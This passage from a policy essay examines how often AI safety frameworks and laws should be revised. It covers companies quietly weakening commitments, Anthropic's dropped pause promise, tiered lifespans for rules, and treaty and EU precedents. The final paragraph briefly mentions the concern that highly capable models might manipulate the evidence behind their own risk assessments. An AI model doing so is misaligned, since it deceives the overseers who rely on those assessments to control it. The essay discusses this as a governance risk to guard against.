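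Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower overall protection, so Schrepel is too harsh in claiming that the Commission can only add uses. More importantly, the study scores what the laws provide, not what has happened under them. Most of the eight laws are too new to show whether a high score leads to better revisions, and US experience gives reason to doubt it, since many of the reviews promised there left no record.

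### What the reviews that changed rules had in common

A review date in the text was clearly not enough. McCray and colleagues could not confirm six of the review cycles, and all six had a date. Outsiders could go to court to enforce the date for air quality reviews, and the EPA still ran late. The AI Act has no penalty for a missed review, so it looks more like the American cycles that lapsed.

Funding also mattered, both for new evidence and for the reviews themselves. The research on particulate matter gave reviewers new evidence to consider. Scientists had a reason to do that research because a review was expected, and few people fund studies of a question that officials regard as closed. In nutrition, panels of scientists used to update the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. After the programme lost its core funding in 1995, they could do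 so only when someone had assembled a group of sponsors.

Evidence then has to reach someone who must decide what to do about it. The EPA's process ends with a decision on whether to change the standard. The highway safety studies did not end with a decision of this kind, and the agency's staff could not name any rule that had changed because of them.

In all five successful programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, is the clearest example. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the regulator and the manufacturer of resisting the Board's advice. The Board can't change a rule itself, but by the time of the 2010 study it had issued more than 10,000 recommendations, and the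 responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them.

This pattern is only suggestive, because McCray and colleagues looked closely at the five programmes that passed and did not report how many of the other 27 had the same separation. If most of them did, the separation can't explain why the five passed and the others didn't. The case for new evidence and a required decision is somewhat stronger, because the highway studies and the rushed review of 1992 show what happened when one or the other was missing.

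None of the five programmes relied on automatic expiry. Pollution limits, aircraft certificates and drug approvals stayed in force during reviews, so a late review left people with an old protection instead of none. In the most prominent cases, Congress imposed the reviews, rather than the regulators themselves. It created the EPA's air quality review cycle and made the aviation accident investigators independent.

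## Does frequent revision weaken a commitment?

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, decide when to review them and approve the changes. No outside body has the power over these companies that Congress and the courts had over the American agencies. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that frequent revision weakens commitments. The bigger problem is that a company can loosen a commitment on its own, without notice, just when keeping it becomes expensive.

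### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker has good reason to adopt it now but will have good reason to abandon it later, even if everything happens as expected. For example, to discourage kidnappers, a government may announce that it will never pay ransoms, but after a kidnapping it would rather pay. If kidnappers can foresee this, the announcement won't deter them.

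A promise to pause AI development is similar. The company benefits as soon as it makes the promise, because cautious researchers are more willing to join and lawmakers may feel less need to act. The losses from pausing may come years later, when the company has already had most of the benefit.

Let *x* be the company's loss from keeping the promise and *r* its loss from withdrawing it, through reduced trust, departing staff and the work of writing a new text. A company that considers only its own interests keeps the promise as long as *x* is less than *r*. If *r* is 20, it keeps the promise when *x* is 10 and withdraws it when *x* is 50. The promise therefore restrains the company only when keeping it requires a relatively small sacrifice.

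Frequent revision could lower *r*, since people probably pay less attention to the ninth version of a company's commitments than to the second. But a high *r* can also keep bad promises in place. If a promised safeguard costs 50 and protects nobody, a company facing an *r* of 100 will still keep it. Ideally, companies could easily correct mistaken promises but would find it hard to withdraw useful ones. This is difficult to arrange because companies and their critics often disagree about which promises are mistaken.

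### How companies changed their promises

The best evidence on this comes from Zhu, who compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. Of the 710 commitments covered, 536 were in the earlier version of a pair and the rest were new in the later one. For each earlier commitment, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it in the later version.

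A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, how much the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength was not. Moving a commitment to another document or to a list of recommendations counted as weakening it, as did strengthening it in one way while weakening it in another.

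Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was announced if readers could learn from that account alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or its general type, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft's changelog, for instance, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that discussions of the framework would become less frequent. A change was silent if the account didn't mention it at all. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not.

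| Revision | Time since earlier version | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | Weakening share of changes to existing commitments | Silent changes, strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 13 months | 73 | 47 | 82% | 56% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 9 months | 69 | 56 | 93% | 67% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 16 months | 41 | 30 | 94% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 8 months | 33 | 17 | 74% | 75% |
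| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 7 months | 39 | 6 | 38% | 48% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 14 months | 49 | 11 | 46% | 67% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 12 months | 40 | 9 | 69% | 86% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 25 months | 17 | 11 | 73% | 71% |
| xAI, 20 February 2025 | 10 days | 42 | 1 | 100% | No account |
| xAI, August 2025 | 6 months | 42 | 17 | 63% | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 | 4 months | 43 | 1 | 25% | No account |
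| xAI, June 2026 | 6 months | 48 | 24 | 71% | No account |

Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

The 75% figure excludes 173 material additions, including 57 by Meta and 26 in Anthropic's February rewrite. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Counting changes also treats a promise to pause development the same as a promise to hold a meeting. The 75% figure therefore shows that when companies change an existing promise, they usually weaken it, but it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

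Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed. These accounts left out 252 of 392 material changes (64%) on a strict reading and 118 (30%) on a lenient one. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. The 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this. Meta was more open about a major change. Its changelog stated that the consequence of reaching its "high" risk threshold had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

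Companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they less often made clear how the commitment had changed. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%.

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in companies' accounts of their changes. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that no one in a specialised organisation has a complete view of its work. The people who write a changelog may therefore list only the changes they had in mind. This would explain why the accounts have gaps, but not why the gaps tend to favour the company. The second is that organisations present outsiders with a formal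 structure that differs from what they do, and so talk more about what they add than what they loosen. Zhu thinks this better fits the tendency to favour the company, but draws no conclusion about intent.

### What the study can and cannot show

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the difficult cases. Other runs and other Claude models then checked the results. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies under study, which is another reason to want an independent human check.

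The finding that most changes weakened commitments is much firmer than the lenient rate. On a sample of fifty commitments, two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about whether each had become stronger or weaker, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

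The study also has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether hospitals or banks are any better at announcing changes to their policies.

It also cannot show whether frequent revision causes weakening. The revisions that weakened more than half of a company's commitments came after gaps of eight months or more, while two quick xAI revisions each weakened only one. This is weak evidence that frequent revision is safer, because reasons for change have more time to build up over a long gap. Anthropic weakened about 3.6 commitments a month in the 13 months before October 2024, and about 3.3 a month (four in total) in the 37 days between versions 3.0 and 3.1, which Zhu traced separately. On this thin evidence, frequent revision may just spread the same amount of weakening over more versions. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that wants to loosen its commitments has to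 revise them.

### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Some revisions weakened a commitment by removing a number that outsiders could have checked. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered models that had substantially sped up AI progress, or could do so, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In September 2025 the company cut the number and the years, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though Google's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The revised threshold also no longer covered models that could substantially speed up progress but had not yet been used to do so.

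xAI's framework had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie, before the company would accept the risk of releasing it. xAI also planned to add thresholds on other tests. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general procedure for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

Neither number was very good. A model that lies 49% of the time would have met xAI's standard, and test scores go out of date faster than any other part of a framework. Google's figure was only an example, and a vaguer threshold isn't necessarily higher, since Google could decide that a 1.5-fold speed-up is substantial. But it could also decide that a twofold speed-up isn't, and outsiders would have a weaker basis for objecting.

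Companies can clarify a numerical threshold instead of deleting it. Anthropic rewrote its own threshold for automated research twice after February 2026, but kept the factor of two and added an explanation of what doubling the rate of progress means.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most disputed weakening is Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) called the document a "public commitment" and, in the same sentence, a framework that "will evolve over time". As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The promise changed in two main steps:

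| Version | If safeguards fall behind | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling, delay the release of new models, or both | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Act promptly to bring the interim risk down to acceptable levels | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
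| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay "highly capable" models if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals can show that their own such models are safe and it can't yet match them |

Most of the argument has been about the second step, but Zhu codes the first as a weakening that Anthropic didn't announce. In its changelog for version 2.0, the company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That claim is defensible, because any interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full ones. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that version 2.0 also widened the exception from an extreme emergency to something that could happen in ordinary competition.

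According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification is that one company's pause might not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

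Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite, also doubts that pausing alone would help, but he defends the change mainly as a way to fix flaws in the policy's design. One flaw was that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a ruinous pause, so staff felt pressure to conclude that it had not. Without the threat of a forced pause, they can report a high risk more honestly.

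The original plan also assumed that tests would give clear answers. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But it found that these tests weren't strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Pausing on evidence like this might not have persuaded anyone else to stop. Some of the safeguards in the old policy may also have been impossible to implement. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

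Karnofsky thinks commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as with the filters Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons. He thinks people should ask whether a revision improves the policy rather than presume that any loosening is dishonourable.

Many of the critics accept much of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. The complaint, which Mowshowitz sets out at length, is that other people had relied on the promise. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. When a critic wrote online that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says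 he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. A commitment is supposed to hold even when it is hard to keep. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that the company and many of its staff presented the old commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism".

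Mowshowitz also objects that the old exception applied only if a rival had gone first or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends for the industry. Chris Painter of METR worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options once it believed that pausing alone would do harm: pause anyway, keep the promise and later use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards,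 and that no other leading developer explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think it could have promised more on its own, for example by setting minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse.

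Other companies' revisions since then have been mixed. Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule six weeks later, and xAI weakened half of its commitments in June. But Google's April revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. We can't tell from the timing whether Anthropic influenced any of these changes.

Karnofsky makes a good case for changing the policy and a weaker one for judging every revision purely on its merits. A company knows far more than its readers about its models and its costs, so it can nearly always offer a plausible reason for loosening a promise. If readers accepted every such reason, *r* would fall close to zero. A presumption against weakening promises is useful even when a particular change is justified, because the company still faces some penalty for making it. That penalty can be too large, though. Karnofsky says the original policy would have been far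 less ambitious if its designers had expected people to treat later changes as betrayals.

Anthropic's November 2026 pause on releases complicates the argument. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if the company paused for a long time at serious cost. A pause of a few days that lets training continue doesn't yet meet that condition, but it shows that Anthropic will hold back models when its policy doesn't require it to.

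### Making promises harder to weaken

The simplest safeguard is a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the February 2026 rewrite. The more than 14,000 words of explanation published with that rewrite clearly identified only 28 of its 86 material changes. For version 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, while the two written summaries, read strictly, omitted two of them.

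A redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they weaken anything. It is also little help when a company rewrites the whole document, because nearly all the text is new.

Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing law requires companies to justify or describe their revisions, but not to list each change. Lawmakers would have to define "material", but the Claude models' classifications of which changes were material matched almost perfectly when they used the same written rules. The EU's AI Office already receives each update from companies that have signed the code of practice, so it could compile such lists itself. Companies would also have to keep old versions online so that readers could check the lists.

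Listing the changes to a commitment lets readers see where it was weakened, but doesn't stop a company from weakening it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and openly explained that it was doing so.

Advance notice would give people time to object, but neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) nor California's law requires it. Notice could also improve the text, since the readers who spotted the ambiguity in Anthropic's February threshold for automated research could have pointed it out during a consultation. Thomas says that staff could already see similar drafts for at least three months, so publishing one need not have delayed the rewrite much. If time horizons double every 130 days, they grow by about 38% during a 60-day notice period. A 60-day delay is tolerable for loosening a rule, but a company should be able to add an urgent safeguard at once.

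Outside approval would be a stronger check. Since 2023, Anthropic's board has had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about policy changes, but the Trust can't veto them. Mowshowitz doubts the Trust would restrain the company much anyway, given the Trust's members and Anthropic's past actions. A regulator would be more independent, though it might be slow and would need expert staff. Private reviewers are scarce. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports, and approving policy changes would take similar expertise and independence.

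These checks would do the most good if they applied mainly to weakenings. A company could strengthen a commitment immediately, but would have to give notice and get outside approval before weakening one. Some changes are hard to classify, since 54 of the 306 that Zhu traced both strengthened and weakened commitments. The safest rule is to treat those as weakenings, as Zhu does, unless the company splits them into separate changes.

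Anthropic says the details of its current protections against chemical and biological weapons may change, but promises to keep them "equally or more robust". This lets staff replace an outdated filter without lowering the standard, though the company itself judges whether the new filter is as good as the old one.

Making commitments harder to revise could also leave a company stuck with a harmful rule, or discourage it from promising much in the first place. One solution is to let a company loosen a commitment temporarily, for example for 90 days, after which the old wording would return unless an outside body had approved the change. Under an ordinary sunset clause, by contrast, the commitment would end if nobody acted.

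## Which commitments should last months, years or decades?

Some parts of safety frameworks and AI laws go out of date much faster than others, so they should not all last equally long. Developers need to be able to change tests, numerical thresholds and the details of safeguards within months. Descriptions of dangerous capabilities, the scope of a law and reporting duties should usually last several years. Whistleblower protection, oversight bodies, absolute limits and the procedure for amending everything else should last decades.

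A commitment's lifespan here means how long its wording should normally stay the same. Every few years, people should still review even the commitments meant to last decades, though they will almost never change them.

### Four tests

Four questions help to decide how long a commitment should stand:

- How fast does its subject change?
- How costly is a mistake, and can anyone undo it?
- How much do other people have to plan around it?
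- Who would gain from reopening it?

How quickly a commitment goes out of date is the easiest factor to judge, because companies' revisions show which parts go out of date first. The harm a mistake could cause can justify either a short commitment or a long one. An outdated rule may let a dangerous model through, which is a reason to review it soon. But reviewers may also drop a rule that was working, and restoring it would not undo an epidemic it could have prevented.

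Long-lasting commitments make it easier to plan. A company that builds a more secure data centre to comply with a rule needs the rule to last long enough to justify the expense. An employee who reports a danger needs protection that will still exist if the company retaliates two years later.

Reopening a rule usually benefits the company it restrains, so that company will push for it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the writer David Karpf (2026) doubts that good intentions solve this. He accepts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is worried about AI, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Sometimes reopening a rule benefits the public instead, for instance when the rule doesn't cover a new danger. That is another reason to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen.

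The earlier model of review intervals has room for all four answers. In that model the best interval was √(2*C*/*k*), where *C* is the cost of a review and *k* is how fast the harm from an outdated rule grows. Suppose each review also costs *P* to people who had planned around the old rule, and has a probability *q* of wrongly weakening it, at a cost of *L*. The best interval becomes

*T* = √(2(*C* + *P* + *qL*)/*k*)

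In the earlier example, *C* was 72 units, *k* was one and the best interval was 12 months. If each review also places a burden of 216 units on outsiders, the best interval is 24 months. Adding a 5% chance of a wrong decision that causes a loss of 7,200 units raises it to 36 months. If requiring an outside body to approve any weakening cuts that chance to 1%, the interval falls to about 27 months. Protecting a rule against bad changes therefore makes it safer to review often.

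### Sorting the commitments

The lifespans below are judgments, not measurements, because the oldest AI safety framework is little more than three years old.

| Commitment | Normal life of the wording | Check at least every |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard details | Weeks to months | 3 months |
| Test methods | 3 to 12 months | 3 months |
| Numerical thresholds | About a year | 6 to 12 months |
| Descriptions of dangerous capabilities | 2 to 5 years | 12 months |
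| Legal scope | 3 to 5 years | 2 years |
| Disclosure duties | 5 to 10 years | 2 years |
| Whistleblower protection | Decades | 5 years |
| Oversight bodies | Decades | 5 years |
| Absolute limits | Decades | 5 years |
| Amendment procedures | Decades | 10 years |

Safeguard details last the shortest time because attackers keep looking for ways around them, and staff must be able to block a new attack on the day they discover it. Test methods last a little longer. Anthropic says it can't yet say in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so lawmakers who named the tests in a law would be guessing.

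Numerical thresholds change almost as fast as tests, but companies have to plan around them. A developer may start preparing a training run months ahead and needs to know whether the law will cover the resulting model. Officials could revise the thresholds every year and apply the new ones only to training runs that start after a notice period. That period should be short, because companies could rush to start training before it ends.

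Descriptions of dangerous capabilities have held up better than tests, but they still need a yearly check because researchers may learn that less skilled people can cause the harm, or that people can cause it in another way.

Legal scope is harder to set because too narrow a definition leaves out dangerous models, but companies can't comply with a definition that keeps changing. Lawfare warns that the definitions in many state and federal proposals may not capture future models. The wording can matter just as much when a law covers the right companies. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that this duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, perhaps partly because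 it was unclear whether the duty applied. Regulators can't wait five years to settle a question like that, so they need the power to issue guidance and to cover a model the definition misses, while the definition itself stays the same.

Disclosure duties should last longer than the rules on what the law covers, because readers learn most by comparing reports over several years and because companies have an interest in reporting less. Officials can update the questions a report must answer without reopening the duty to publish one.

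Whistleblower protection does well on every test for a long-lasting commitment. Anthropic's policy bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Complaints about the officer who runs the policy must go to at least one board member. These are good rules, but Anthropic's board could change them at its next meeting, so employees would be safer relying on a statute.

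Oversight bodies need time to recruit specialists, who may not leave well-paid jobs for an agency that could close in two years. How much power these bodies have matters as much as how long they last. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors at AI companies to bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties.

An absolute limit is a ban that no safeguard or benefit can override. It makes sense only for irreversible harms, and it should describe the forbidden result in ordinary language. Legislators should set very few absolute limits, because a badly drafted one would also last for decades.

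Amendment procedures should be the hardest part to change. If a company can rewrite the procedure as easily as a safeguard, it can remove the need for outside approval and then weaken any safeguard.

### Ozone, nuclear weapons and finance

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, makes some commitments easier to change than others. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Speeding up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list requires only an adjustment. Governments try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but if that fails they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notice.

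Governments both adjusted and amended the Montreal Protocol at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, in March 1991, and the amendment after more than two years, in August 1992. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. The 1990 adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out in developed countries by 2000, and further adjustments in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996. HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, weren't on the treaty's list of controlled substances. Governments had to agree on another amendment in 2016 to control them, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

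The treaty also requires governments to assess its controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, which gives the panels time to gather evidence.

The Montreal Protocol's four-year review interval would be far too long for AI, which also has no unit of measurement as stable as a tonne of CFCs. But the protocol specified in advance which decisions could follow a faster procedure, and legislators could do the same for AI.

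The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They extended it indefinitely and agreed to keep reviewing it every five years. The reviews can't change the treaty, so it stayed in force and kept protecting its members when those held in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

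When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, countries without nuclear weapons lost leverage. Until then, they could threaten to limit the extension if the nuclear powers did too little to disarm. Afterwards they could complain at the treaty's reviews but had no renewal to withhold. Legislators would lose similar leverage over AI companies if they gave them permanent exemptions in exchange for temporary safeguards.

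Inspection methods have changed without any amendment to the nuclear treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that earlier inspections had missed. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement for wider inspections. The agreement was designed quickly, but it spread slowly because each country had to accept it separately.

EU financial law is the closest precedent for AI thresholds. Since 2001, the EU has tried to put the main choices in statutes and leave the details to technical rules. Specialist authorities now draft many of these rules, consult the public and send them to the European Commission for adoption. Parliament and the Council can object.

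A 2012 law on derivatives places extra duties on non-financial companies whose trading exceeds a threshold, but leaves the figure to technical rules. The threshold for commodity derivatives was originally €3 billion. When energy prices rose sharply in 2022, companies could exceed it without taking on more contracts. In June, the markets authority proposed raising it to €4 billion, and the change took effect in November. Compute thresholds go out of date in a similar way.

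The drawback is the amount of specialist work this creates. In October 2025 the European Commission postponed 115 of the roughly 430 technical measures that recent financial laws had called for. Legislators can create this work much faster than specialists can do it, and AI has fewer specialists than finance.

### What the 2026 proposals would fix

Several AI companies published plans for legislation in 2026. In June, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In November, it published a shorter statement on limits to AI's capabilities, *People must remain in control of the future*. On the same day, Amodei (2026) set out five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Microsoft followed in December with *AI Safety Can't Wait*.

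| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, government testing, outside evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successors, and power to block training or release | Capability thresholds, and the safety and security they call for |
| OpenAI, June | A permanent testing agency, yearly audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and tests before release | Testing standards, which later versions need new tests, and the agency's future tasks |
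| OpenAI, November | The principle that AI should not outgrow human control | The limits themselves |
| Microsoft, December | Government testing, limits on the most dangerous uses, and authority to step in | How strongly the government steps in |

Under Amodei's plan, developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei had earlier suggested two ways to control the industry's pace: limiting the computing power used for capabilities research and setting capability thresholds. He now prefers the thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. This lets officials adjust the thresholds, which are the part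 of the plan that changes fastest.

The length of the waiting period is less suited to being fixed in law. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The right length depends on how long evaluators need to examine a model, which will change as models and testing tools improve. Congress could set a minimum and let the agency lengthen it.

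Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. This label makes them weaker, but it also lets readers know how long to rely on them. A similar label on Anthropic's first safety policy might have prevented much of the later argument about its promise to pause.

Under OpenAI's June plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, institutions would last a long time but their methods would change often. The plan would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, a permanent legal basis. CAISI would develop standards and take on new tasks gradually, as it gained staff and expertise. In a critique with the same title, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the plan's most important requirements rely on methods that don't yet exist. That is a good reason to leave the methods out of the statute,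 but companies might then be legally required to pass tests that nobody has written. Legislators would need to specify what companies must do until the tests are ready.

The default in OpenAI's plan is a worse problem. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A shortage of staff or computers would therefore lead to less testing. OpenAI reasonably wants to prevent an overloaded agency from holding up useful products indefinitely. But when a danger is irreversible, delaying the release and letting the developer appeal would be safer.

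The November statement proposes limits that rise as companies prove their safeguards but, as Parekh notes, it specifies no role for government and no enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to having no limits at all. That is a little unfair, because a limit that rises only after a company has proved its safeguards could still hold the company back. But a company that judges its own proof could raise the limit whenever it wanted.

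Microsoft deals with uncertainty by asking legislators to authorise responses before anyone needs them, so that they don't have to debate the strongest powers in the week after a disaster. Governments could start with requests for information, extra testing and conditions on release. If the danger grew, they could restrict access to computing power or place some activities under stronger public control.

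*Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wants to bar private companies from using AI designed to break encryption or AI that autonomously builds ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power. Both descriptions need refining before they go into a lasting law, because security researchers break encryption to find its weaknesses, and a company could argue that any computing budget, however large, is a limit. A durable ban could forbid the activity when it lacks meaningful human oversight and let an agency define how much computing power is too much.

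The companies also disagree about who can correct an outdated national law. OpenAI would stop states from regulating the same frontier risks once a federal framework exists. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Companies find a single national rule easier to plan around, but if Congress let it become outdated, no state could fill the gap. Anthropic's June proposal took a middle position in which Congress would override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That requirement protects people when the federal law passes, but not five years later, unless someone compares the laws again.

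### A biological-weapons commitment in three layers

Anthropic's current policy on existing kinds of biological weapons describes the danger, the company's safeguards and a standard the company recommends to the whole industry. The standard is that a developer should present a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

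A hypothetical law could split the same material into three layers:

| | Purpose | Danger and standard | Tests and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Developers must not significantly help anyone to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon | Who could do what with a model's help, and how reliably the developer must prevent it | Current tests, filters, access rules and security measures |
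| Normal life | Decades | 2 to 5 years | Weeks to months |
| Review interval | 5 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| Trigger | The regulator finds a route to mass deaths that the wording misses | A trial or real attack shows that less skilled people can succeed | Someone gets past a filter, a test becomes too easy, or a new model arrives |
| Owner | Legislature | Regulator, after public consultation | A named officer at the company |
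| If nobody acts | The ban stays | The standard stays | The last safeguards stay, and the developer may not release a more capable model |

A commitment's purpose can be stated without technical terms. Anthropic already does something similar in its threshold for novel weapons, which defines catastrophic harm partly by comparison with COVID-19. A judge could still understand that comparison in 30 years.

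Suppose that in February an outsider finds wording that gets past the filter. Staff close the gap within three days and report it to the regulator. In April, models score full marks on the test of laboratory knowledge, and the officer replaces it with a harder one. In August, a trial shows that people who studied science only at school can complete steps that the standard had assumed would need a degree. The regulator then reviews its own layer four months early and widens the description of who might be dangerous, and the company has to adjust its filters to match. None of these changes requires amending the statute.

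The layers also need a rule to keep them apart, because an officer could otherwise swap a hard test for an easy one and call it a technical update. To prevent this, the company could run both tests on the same models. If the old test flagged a model as dangerous and the new one didn't, the regulator would have to approve the change.

Some apparent details should be decided at a higher level. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters so that a vaccine researcher, for instance, can get answers that a stranger can't. Who counts as trusted can matter more than how good the filter is. The regulator should set the criteria for exemptions, and the company should apply them to individual users.

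A company could adopt this structure now, without a law, but it would then control all three layers. Its board might be responsible for the slowest-changing layer and need an outside body's consent to weaken it. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

### Would faster progress defeat any schedule?

If capabilities double every 30 days instead of every 130, they grow about eightfold between quarterly reviews. At that rate, they grow fourfold during a review that takes 60 days from the first warning to a new rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that capabilities were already advancing too fast for work on preventing risks to keep up.

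Giving commitments different lifespans helps somewhat because less has to change quickly. A growth trigger, like the one in Anthropic's old testing rule, would also make reviews of tests and thresholds happen sooner.

A review can't take less time than its slowest necessary step. A laboratory trial with human volunteers may take months, and AI can't make the volunteers learn faster. AI could speed up the analysis, but reviewers would then depend on the systems they are judging. Anthropic's policy warns that highly capable models might manipulate the evidence, and calls for very high standards of proof once such models do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

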